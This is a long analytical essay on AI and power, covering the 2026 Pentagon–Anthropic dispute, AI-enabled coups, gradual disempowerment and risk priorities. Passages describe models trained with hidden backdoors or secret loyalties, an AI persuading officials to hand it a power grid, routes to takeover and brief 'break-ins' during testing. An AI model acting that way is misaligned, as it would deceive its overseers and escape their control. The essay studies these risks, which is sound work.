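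At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the 5 p.m. deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth banned military contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. Several agencies cut off access the same day.

Removing Claude from the military took much longer. The Pentagon's technology chief confirmed that about 90 per cent of its classified AI work had moved to other models by 10 September (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). In early October, Prensa Libre, carrying BBC reporting, said that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude (2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). The Pentagon had missed its original target of late August because so many systems contained Claude, according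 to 정 (2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). One was Maven, a data platform run by the contractor Palantir, where Claude helped to sort and analyse intelligence. Palantir's technology chief said that the change hadn't hindered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*), though Palantir has an interest in reassuring its customer.

#### Who could compel whom

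Anthropic owned Claude but had little control over what the military did with it, which complicates the ownership claim. Its restrictions were only terms in a contract. The California court found that once the military had a model, Anthropic couldn't see what people asked it, change it or switch it off. The company's real options were to refuse the new terms, complain publicly and sue.

The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in 1962 that one party's power over a second equals the second's dependence on the first, and that this dependence falls when the second has alternatives. Hegseth made the same point when he told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. As long as one of them will accept the Pentagon's terms, another company that refuses them changes only who supplies the AI, not what the military may do with it. This is an example of the competition claim, although people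 who think the restrictions were wrong wouldn't call the result a harm.

The government still depended on Anthropic, however. In April, nine days after a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its new model for defensive cybersecurity. News reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. If officials wanted Mythos because other companies had nothing as good, then capability did bring power in this case, but to Anthropic rather than to the model.

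The government had far more power to compel than Anthropic did, but the courts could limit that power. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| What the government did | What the courts decided |
|---|---|
| Ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology | Unlawful (California, August) |
| Banned military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Unlawful (California, August) |
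| Excluded Anthropic from national security systems under a law that dates from 2010 | Unlawful (California, August) |
| Excluded Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain under a 2018 law | Lawful (Washington, September), with a request for rehearing pending |

The California court concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining claim was that officials couldn't trust the company.

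In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges held that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). That fear concerns future versions more than the ones the military already had, which Anthropic couldn't alter. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two judges had also stressed at the hearing how unpredictable AI is. But unpredictability is equally a reason to distrust the models that replaced Claude.

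Lazar's question of who has the right to decide underlies the legal arguments. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the think tank America First Policy Institute, filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a technology that the military depends on (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC*). Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic answers that the Washington ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse shows that Patel joined a brief supporting Anthropic.

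On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), Samuel Morse predicts that the court will agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive. Even a complete victory wouldn't put Claude back in military systems, since the California court accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes.

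The dispute gives mixed support to the idea that institutions will withhold power from AI. The Pentagon took power away from one supplier by removing a model that many of its systems relied on, and nothing suggests that the model could have prevented this. But the Pentagon's reliance on AI probably grew. It gave the work to models from other companies, including Google, xAI and OpenAI, and in September officials described the first wide deployments of advanced models tuned for military use (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In January Hegseth had ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow any lawful use.

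### If institutions listen to AI

An institution's power comes from people's decisions and beliefs. Officials follow orders, banks honour signatures and citizens accept a government as legitimate. A very capable AI system might influence those people, or they might simply hand it the decisions, so institutions may not remain an outside check on AI. This is the most serious objection to the power account because even if power comes from authority and trust, an AI system might be able to acquire both.

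Alexander and his colleagues make a version of this objection in the AI Futures Project essay. They expect companies with superintelligent AI to use it to overcome bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. AI could also influence regulation in ways that make it easier to use AI in government, which would give it more influence. They mention the tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025 as a possible early sign. The method used to calculate them made little economic sense, but four popular AI models suggested the same method when people asked how to calculate tariffs. The government denied using AI. The resemblance proves little, since people might also have thought of such a crude formula, but it shows how an AI system could affect world trade through one conversation with a staff member.

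People can also hand decisions to AI without an AI persuading them to. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare removed because it didn't want a supplier to have a veto, and no AI system had argued for the change. Removing a ban from a contract does not by itself let software choose whom to kill, but it removes one of the obstacles.

Defenders of the power account can reply that important decisions rarely depend on one person. Suppose an AI system needs five officials' approval to take control of a power grid, and has an 80 per cent chance of persuading each of them. If they judge independently, the chance that all five agree is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Any of them might also raise the alarm, and rival AI systems might be advising some of them. The persuasion experiments so far give little reason to think that AI could reliably get officials to do something that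 would make them lose their jobs.

This reply has two weaknesses. If the system could persuade each official 99 per cent of the time, all five would agree about 95 per cent of the time, so adding officials doesn't help much against an extremely persuasive system. The officials may also not be independent. If all five ask the same AI model for advice and trust it equally, persuading one is nearly as good as persuading all of them, and the chance goes back up towards 80 per cent. That could happen without any plot, because one product was the best or the cheapest. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for decentralisation therefore makes sense even if their forecasts about AI turn out to be wrong.

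To refuse a system, an institution also has to be able to manage without it. People who can't could lose influence gradually, or to a small group that controls the system, even if the AI never tries to persuade anyone. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude, even with other AI models ready to take over. It hasn't tried to find out how long it would need to do the same work without AI.

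## How AI could disempower people without turning against its makers

The Pentagon's dependence on AI is new, but governments have always depended on people, who have sometimes stopped them by refusing to cooperate. On 13 March 1920, the politician Wolfgang Kapp and General Walther von Lüttwitz seized Berlin with several thousand soldiers, and Germany's elected government fled. Senior civil servants refused Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and millions of workers went on strike. He gave up after four days.

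Kapp had enough soldiers to take a capital, but not enough officials and workers to run a country. AI that could do their jobs would remove this obstacle for someone like him, even if it only followed his instructions. This would be an extreme concentration of power, in which a few people gain control that others can no longer check. AI could also make people less necessary to companies and governments that have no plans to seize power. Humans would then lose influence step by step, which researchers call gradual disempowerment.

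### Fifty helpers or five

Suppose a plot needs 50 helpers, and each independently complies with probability 0.9. The chance that all 50 comply is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. If obedient AI systems take over 45 of the jobs, the plot needs only five people, and the chance rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. It rises because fewer people are in a position to refuse, even though they are as loyal to the constitution as before.

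Plotters can replace people who refuse to help. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the Chinese 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The authorities removed him, and the army went in without him. If plotters need 50 helpers and each person they ask independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, asking 55 people instead of 50 raises their chance of finding enough help from 0.5 to 52 per cent, provided that those who refuse keep quiet. Refusal therefore protects people much better when those who refuse also warn others. Replacing soldiers and officials with AI would leave fewer people who knew about the plot.

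Helpers don't decide independently either. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup mostly try to end up on the winning side, so one unit's refusal or compliance can lead others to do the same. Copies of an AI model are an extreme case, because they are likely to make the same choice for the same reasons.

| Who carries out the plot | Chance of enough help |
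|---|---|
| 50 people, all of them needed | 0.5% |
| Any 50 out of 55 people, with silent refusers | 52% |
| 5 people, plus AI that always obeys | 59% |
| 50 copies of one model that has a 90% chance of obeying | 90% |

The last row assumes that the copies all obey or all refuse, which can also make a plot less likely to succeed. If developers trained the model so well that it had only a 0.1 per cent chance of obeying an unlawful order, the plot would be less likely to succeed than with 50 people. Human refusal doesn't always protect a constitution. In 1920 most of the German army refused to fight Kapp's men, so the government had to flee. A model that reliably refused unlawful orders might protect a constitution better, but only if the plotters couldn't retrain or replace it.

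### Routes to a coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied these dangers in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. They think AI more capable than humans could allow a very small group, or even one person, to take over an established democracy, and they describe three ways this could happen.

In the simplest case, a head of state or military leader replaces people with AI systems that are loyal only to him. He can do this without announcing a coup. A government might automate its offices to save money and its army to keep up with a rival, and each contract might be legal. The danger would come from who had final authority over the systems. If they followed the leader's orders even when a court had declared those orders unlawful, he could later use the systems against the court.

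A second route is for an AI developer to build *secret loyalties* into its systems. An army might buy robots that pass every security test but side with the developer's chief executive during a crisis. If developers use existing models to help train new ones, a secretly loyal model might pass its loyalty on to them.

Experiments suggest that a developer could give a model hidden loyalties. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, while the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed. Auditors may therefore be able to find hidden loyalties if the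 developer gives them enough access, but a chief executive who had planted one would have every reason to refuse.

The third route depends on the leaders of an AI project having exclusive access to systems that are far better than any others at hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy. If AI had also automated AI research, a small lead could grow quickly. A few executives might then use many thousands of copies to carry out a private plan without any human employee noticing. They would have to turn these abilities into control of an army or a government, so this route needs more capable AI than the other two.

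Amodei worries about similar tools in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat an army and follow individual citizens. Surveillance systems could read a country's communications and list the people who disagree with the government, including those who never said so openly. A personal AI agent could gather information about someone over years and gradually change that person's opinions. An AI adviser, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck", could plan how to use the other tools together.

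Current autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and Amodei thinks there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". His example in *Policy on the AI Exponential* is a drone army that obeys unlawful orders trained soldiers would be more likely to object to.

Amodei ranks the likely culprits by how much he fears them. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because it combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a surveillance state. Next come democracies with advanced AI, then other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and finally AI companies. Amodei runs one of those companies and has sold AI to the US military, so he has an interest in whom people blame and suspect. But he gives good reasons for including democracies and his own industry. Democratic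 safeguards depend partly on how many people it takes to use force, and AI companies have the models, the expertise and daily contact with millions of users. He thinks companies mainly lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei attributes the danger of a surprise seizure of power to the "enormous returns to intelligence" as well as to the speed of AI progress. Defenders of the power account often resist linking that danger to intelligence. Amodei wants checks on the power of both governments and companies, though he expects AI's intelligence to be the reason those checks are so necessary.

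### Rivals, and the difficulty of ruling

Other people will have AI too, which is a real obstacle to seizing power. A president who tried would have to deal with courts, regional governments, companies and foreign countries, some of which might have systems as good as his. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, and only about half succeeded, even though the plotters presumably thought their chances were good.

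Amodei accepts that drones can fight drones and that better AI can improve cyberdefence. But he argues that such defences will work only if the defenders have AI of comparable quality and quantity, so safety depends on a balance of power in AI. He fears that whoever is ahead in AI could keep extending their lead by using each generation to build the next. Nuclear weapons might not restore the balance, because an advanced AI could locate submarines or interfere with the people and satellites that control a nuclear response. A takeover through propaganda and surveillance might also never produce an obvious moment to threaten a nuclear strike.

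Even a stable balance between countries would not protect their citizens. Amodei describes a world divided into autocratic blocs, none of which can conquer the others, but each of which has enough AI to control its own population. Rivals could prevent a domestic coup only if they could act inside the country. A second AI company helps little if the government can shut it down or if both companies supply the same general.

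The other difficulty begins once a coup has succeeded, because the country still needs electricity, medical care and food. Robots remain far less advanced than software, so for some time a new regime would depend on electricians and lorry drivers who could strike, as German workers did in 1920. But many dictators have ruled workers who would have liked to strike, using police and informers to stop them from organising. AI that replaced only the police and informers could therefore make a dictator much safer, even if human workers still did everything else.

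This suggests that the order of automation matters a great deal. If a country automates its factories before its police, unemployed workers still face human officers, who have unemployed relatives and may not want to shoot the workers. If it automates the police first, the economy still needs workers, but they have a much harder time using that as leverage.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a slower danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because they need people. People influence these institutions through their work as well as by voting and shopping. Companies, governments and cultural movements that depend on human workers, soldiers and audiences can't neglect them completely. AI could remove this protection even if no system had a secret plan and capability grew steadily.

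Companies compete for people as workers and customers. If AI can do most jobs better and more cheaply, wages make up a smaller share of companies' spending, and workers have less money to buy what companies sell. Companies might then shift towards producing for governments, other automated companies and the owners of AI. People could also lose their part in business decisions. A manager who overruled an AI's better judgement would cost her employer money, so employers facing competition might stop letting managers overrule AI.

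Culture depends on people to create things and pass them on, so an idea that badly hurts its believers will usually have trouble keeping them. AI can write songs, news and political arguments, choose who sees them, and act as a friend who discusses them. Content could then spread even if it does little for anyone except the company that earns money from it. For instance, an AI companion that keeps a lonely person talking all evening could succeed commercially even if that person would have been happier going out.

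States need taxpayers, officials, soldiers and a population that mostly obeys the law without being forced to. A state that collected its taxes from AI companies and ran its offices and army with AI would depend on them much less. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the result as an effective bureaucracy without real democratic participation.

Each change can make the others harder to reverse. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying for laws that favour AI, and those laws speed up its adoption. People who rely on AI for company and advice may object less to AI officials. A government that depends less on workers' taxes has less reason to protect their jobs. *Memetic Capture* (2026) places culture at the start of the process, because that is where people form the values they later use to govern the economy and the state.

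That ordering is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. *Memetic Capture* says that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and changed election results, but cites only a work from 2014. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) tested one part of this idea during the 2020 US election. For three months, they showed consenting Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order instead of their algorithmic feeds. The change had no detectable effect on how polarised the users were. Three months is too short to rule out slow changes in a whole society, but the result means that researchers shouldn't treat the cultural effect as proven.

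### Automated firms

Patel's description of automated firms shows how people might lose economic influence without any sinister plan. In a 2025 essay, he pointed out that today's companies can't copy their best people, so they have to find and train new ones, and much of what an employee knows is lost when she leaves. A fully automated firm could copy its best engineer as many times as its computing budget allowed. Copies of its chief executive could read every report and follow every project, then share what they had learned.

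A successful automated firm could also copy its entire way of working to a new site, which human companies find very hard. If this let good practices spread faster than they do now, firms that kept people in important roles might fall behind. If two companies start with equal sales, and the automated one grows 20 per cent a year while the other grows 5 per cent, the automated one will sell nearly four times as much after ten years, without doing anything that would normally alarm a regulator.

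Whether automated firms disempower people depends on who gets the profits and who can change the rules. The firms might make their customers richer while owners and regulators stayed in control. They would be a bigger danger if governments expected to lose industry to other countries by restraining them. The competition claim would then apply to governments too, since each might prefer to keep people in charge but be unwilling to do so alone.

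Even in Patel's account, these firms would need very capable AI to succeed, because a firm that made a million copies of a mediocre engineer would mostly make mistakes faster.

### Living off rents

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare an AI-dominated economy to what political scientists call rentier states, countries that live off income from a natural resource such as oil. A government that depends on taxing its people has a practical reason to educate them, keep them healthy and protect businesses. A government with plenty of oil money doesn't have this reason. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken the incentive to look after people even more than oil does, because oil states still need people as officials and soldiers, and oil eventually runs out.

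But oil states have turned out very differently from one another. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s.

| Child deaths per 1,000 births | 1971 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
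| Oman | 159 | 9 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 |

Resource wealth doesn't have to make a government neglect its people. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for a tax on AI use, overlooks this when it says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is certainly wrong about Oman and Saudi Arabia. The paper argues more convincingly that a government has a reason to pass a law sharing out the income from AI while it still needs its workers, and might not have one later.

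Eibl and Hertog think rulers such as Oman's spent generously because they faced a credible threat of revolt. If that's right, people who weren't needed for their work could still bargain by threatening unrest. Drago and Laine doubt this would work against a state with advanced AI, which could spot organisers early and use drones against an uprising. The fast and slow mechanisms combine here, because people who had lost their economic importance would need the ability to revolt more, but machines that obeyed the government would have made revolt much harder.

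Norway is the most encouraging case. It saved its oil money in a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen and remained one of the world's most democratic countries. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that strong democracies mostly avoided this decline. The finding suggests that people should strengthen democratic institutions before AI provides a large share of government income. But oil provides only about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue, and Norwegians still do the country's work, so Norway's success doesn't show what would happen if the state needed neither their taxes nor their labour.

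### Owners, voters and advisers

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* describes the hope, contrary to its title, that people could lose their jobs but still own the machines and live off the income from an economy run by AI. This hope isn't absurd, since shareholders already receive profits from companies whose work they barely understand.

Share ownership is very unequal, though. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of American households own about nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, and the poorest half own about 1 per cent. If most income came from shares, many people would depend on whatever the government chose to give them. A public fund like Norway's could spread ownership more widely, but a later government could change who benefits.

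Property is also only as secure as the institutions that enforce it. Japan's samurai had a hereditary right to stipends, which began when their rulers needed them as warriors. In the 1870s the new government built an army of conscripts with modern weapons, and in 1876 it forced the samurai to exchange their stipends for bonds that were often worth much less. When some samurai rebelled in 1877, the conscripts defeated them. Many samurai, including the leaders who ended the stipends, did well as officials in the new state, so being useful seems to have protected them better than their hereditary right did.

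People would also still have votes. In discussing companies that humans own and AI systems run, *How to Count AIs* (2026) answers worries about disempowerment partly by pointing out that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners are good evidence that votes can protect people who don't work. They do little paid work, yet politicians in rich democracies rarely dare to cut their pensions.

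However, pensioners have working children, and they vote in a system that working people also have reasons to defend. Nobody knows whether elections would remain as effective if almost no one worked. A vote only changes policy if officials carry out the result and voters can learn independently what the government is doing. A ruler who controls an automated army can ignore the result. If everyone gets their political information from a few AI systems, he may also be able to use those systems to influence how people vote.

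Everyone might have a loyal AI adviser to explain laws, negotiate wages and warn of danger. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* grants that this would help, but points out that companies and states pursue their own goals and would have AI too. Its illustration starts with individuals having 60 per cent of the world's agency, companies 20 per cent and states 20 per cent. If personal advisers doubled what individuals could do, while larger systems multiplied what companies and states could do by six, the individuals' share would fall to a third. Individuals could do more than before, but would be less able to get their way against companies and states.

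This argument holds only if AI helps institutions more than individuals. It might, because companies and states can afford more computing power. But AI could instead help individuals more, for instance by making legal advice cheap for people who can't afford a lawyer. Companies already have lawyers, so cheap legal advice would reduce their advantage over individuals.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing over decisions would be bad, since humans are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI could make better decisions on their behalf. Someone who lets an AI choose her pension investments because it chooses better hasn't lost much, as long as she can take back control of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it, so depending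 on AI is not enough by itself.

### Would people push back?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* puts the gradual danger at about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. One reason is that people could respond to problems as they appeared. Jedlička develops this objection more fully, arguing that gradual scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down, so society slides towards catastrophe while hardly anyone resists. He expects people to form movements, fight over AI and change course, partly because they will respond to what they expect AI to do before it happens.

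There's already some evidence of this. Amodei wrote in June 2026 of a remarkable public backlash against unregulated AI. But a backlash doesn't always succeed, and people can push back only with the influence they still have. If their influence is measured from 0 to 100, automation might remove 3 points a year, while people can win back up to 5 per cent of whatever they have. At 100 they can recover 5 points a year, more than they lose. Below 60 they can't recover as much as they lose, so their influence falls, and it falls faster each year. At 50, for example, they can recover only 2.5 points. These numbers are invented, but they show how Jedlička could be right about a society that resists early and wrong about one that waits.

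Faster technological change could make waiting more dangerous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the technological change of the last century happening ten times as fast. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Elections and legal deadlines wouldn't speed up to match. Aligned AI advisers might help people decide faster, but people have to agree to share power before anyone has enough of it to refuse.

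Another criticism, from *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, is that Kulveit and colleagues' framework assumes institutions already serve people well enough for them to notice problems and correct them. If many people already have little influence, a fall in the average could hide that some of them had no influence to lose. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and more evidence for its empirical claims. That complaint is still fair, since nobody has a good measure of how much influence people have over their economy or government.

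Researchers have begun to measure disempowerment on a smaller scale, in individual conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might be distorting users' beliefs, replacing their value judgements or leading them to act against their own values. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment, which is worrying if companies train models to please users. The study measured only potential harm, because the researchers mostly couldn't see what users did afterwards.

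The study links these conversations to society as a whole by suggesting that, before AI replaces people, teams of people and AI will outcompete people working alone. If the people on those teams mostly accept what the AI proposes, the work may stop reflecting their values even though their names are still on it.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) examines how a system that can only give advice could disempower its user, and concludes that the dangerous capability is persistence rather than intelligence. Suppose 1 in 100 of the system's recommendations is harmful, and a careful user checks 95 per cent of them and catches every bad one she checks. Harmful advice then gets past her 0.05 per cent of the time. After months of good advice, she checks only 10 per cent, and the figure rises to 0.9 per cent. The system's intelligence hasn't changed, but its harmful influence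 has grown 18-fold. A safety test at launch would have missed this, because her trust grew later.

That is a little too strong. The system needs some capability, because she would soon stop trusting it if it often gave obviously bad advice. But it only has to be good enough that checking its advice seems like a waste of time, which is a much lower standard than superintelligence.

### How capable would the AI have to be?

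These dangers differ widely in how much capability they require. The estimates below are rough.

| Danger | What the AI must do | What people must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance | Transcribe and sort enormous numbers of messages | Access to the data |
| Unchecked advice | Be right often enough that people stop checking | Trust and regular use |
| A loyal police force or army | Handle weapons and follow orders in confusing situations | Weapons and authority |
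| A secret loyalty | Pass tests and recognise the right moment to act | A place in the armed forces |
| A coup by an AI project's leaders | Greatly outperform experts at strategy and hacking | Computing power without oversight |
| Full economic displacement | Do nearly all jobs more cheaply, including physical ones | Owners and laws that allow it |

The first two, surveillance and unchecked advice, need little more than current AI can do, so they would be worth worrying about even if AI progress stopped tomorrow. The last two require AI close to what defenders of the intelligence account predict, even though it would be working for its owners throughout.

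Full economic displacement is the most demanding route to disempowerment, because scarce human work becomes more valuable when everything around it gets cheaper. A simplified model based on Kording and Marinescu's work illustrates this. Suppose people supply all the physical work, AI supplies all the intelligence, and competition sets each side's pay according to what a little more of its input would add. Both start with half the income. If intelligence then becomes ten times as abundant, people's share rises to 91 per cent when intelligence is hard to substitute for physical work (*r* = −1), but falls to 24 per cent when substitution is easy (*r* = 0.5). So bottlenecks could increase workers' bargaining power for a while. Workers would lose it if AI learned to build and operate cheap robots, since the physical work would no longer depend on them.

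A coup requires far less automation than full displacement, because a ruler has to replace only the people whose refusal could stop him, and they may be a small part of the workforce. A coup is therefore possible with less capable AI, and how soon the danger arises depends heavily on which jobs governments automate first.

A ruler who removed the people who could refuse his orders would also remove the people who could stop his AI if it turned out to be misaligned, and by then the AI would already command the army. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI to carry it out and couldn't easily use humans to control it.

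## Which risks deserve priority, and what each account would do

Governments that want to prevent both coups and misaligned AI must also deal with harms that AI already causes, and their money, staff and legislative time are limited. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for a theft he hadn't committed, after facial recognition software matched his old driving licence photo to a blurry picture of the thief. Kenyan workers who labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help make ChatGPT safer took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, *Time* reported in 2023. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software measured illness by past medical spending, but the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so it underestimated Black patients' needs.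 Correcting the fault would have raised their share of the places from about 18 to 47 per cent.

### What each account puts first

The table below works out each account's priorities from its premises. Individual writers don't always follow them.

| Danger | Intelligence account | Power account |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | Top, because a system that outthinks everyone may leave no chance to correct the mistake | Bottom, because people would first have to hand over a lot of control and could stop along the way |
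| Seizure of power by people | Close behind, because whoever commands such a system gains its abilities | High, because AI adds to power that rulers and companies already have |
| Gradual disempowerment | Lower, because it leaves more time to respond | High, because competition can cause it even if nobody wants it |
| Present harms | Lowest, because societies can recover from them | High, because they are certain and fall on people with little power to object |

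Amodei believes the returns to intelligence are enormous, but he also worries a great deal about governments. Defenders of the power account disagree about where to start. Those who stress ownership would start with the companies, while those who stress consent would start with whoever commands the police and the army.

Priority depends on how much a risk can be reduced as well as how large it is. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 10 per cent and a research programme would cut it by a hundredth, or 0.1 percentage points. If the chance of a power seizure is 4 per cent and spending the same money on preventing one would cut that chance by a tenth, the reduction is 0.4 points, four times as much. So someone could think takeover is the bigger danger and still spend the next million pounds on preventing power seizures.

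### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

The table separates present harms from threats to humanity's survival. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that they may be connected. She calls a risk *decisive* if an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system taking control, could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A risk is *accumulative* if smaller harms could build up and weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

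Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made people distrust the news and each other, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and countries too busy with their own crises to cooperate drift into war.

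This could happen without any single disastrous AI system. Suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than 100, and each of five AI-related problems lowers that limit by 10. A society with one of the problems would have a limit of 90 and survive a shock of 60, but a society with all five would have a limit of 50 and break. An official who assessed the problems one at a time would rate each as minor and miss their combined effect.

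If Kasirzadeh is right, someone who cares only about humanity's survival still has a reason to work on surveillance and job losses. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that harms from existing AI could make other threats to humanity worse.

The weakest step is from collapse to *permanent* collapse. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic is evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, not that the world can't recover from one. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, people live in many different places and circumstances, so an argument for extinction has to explain why adaptation would fail everywhere.

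Narayanan and Kapoor say their priorities roughly match the accumulative view, but they disagree with Kasirzadeh on two points. Her scenario relies heavily on attackers, whereas they worry about the ordinary course of capitalism. They also think the resulting harms, though extremely serious, are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. Gradual disempowerment differs from both views because it does not require a collapse.

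### Can a risk be too speculative?

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that we don't know whether the risk is really zero and further research could tell us. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit us or not, and astronomers settled the question with more measurements. By contrast, if an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 per cent, more research probably won't settle it, because the outcome depends on things that haven't happened yet.

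Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk of catastrophic misalignment might be zero because organisations test systems on unimportant jobs before trusting them with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before letting it run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a system might behave well in tests and badly later, but regard this as an engineering problem. The 2026 break-ins are a problem for this argument because they happened during the kind of testing that is supposed to catch such behaviour safely.

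Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project reject the distinction, noting that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in one. Someone who could see the future would put both nuclear war and AI catastrophe at either 0 or 100 per cent. Alexander and his colleagues add that Narayanan and Kapoor's main worries also fail the test, since nobody knows for certain that AI will erode social trust.

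They also object that even a sound distinction wouldn't justify giving speculative risks less attention. At the beginning of March 2020, Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. One camp extrapolated its growth and expected a pandemic. The other pointed out that the world rarely changes that fast, and that nobody had yet shown the virus would spread as well outside China. Waiting for proof would have meant acting too late. Alexander and his colleagues anticipate the complaint that they picked a scare that came true, unlike the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. They answer that people should act on their best estimate, and that being very unsure of a danger is no reason to act as if it didn't exist.

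The distinction still seems useful, but the asteroid suggests a different lesson. Astronomers treated a 2 per cent chance as a reason to point more telescopes at YR4. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree, since they want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal of AI policy. The disagreement is over what to do while the research continues. Waiting is sensible if the evidence will arrive early enough for us to act before the harm occurs. The asteroid was seven years away, but people who expect AI to improve itself rapidly doubt we would get much warning.

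### Few hands or many

Policies that protect people from AI may leave them less protected from the people who control it. Nonproliferation limits who can build or hold the most capable AI, for example through export controls on chips, licences for developers or a ban on releasing models for anyone to download. If only a handful of organisations have dangerous systems, a government can watch them all. But those organisations, or a government that controls them, may become too powerful for anyone else to check.

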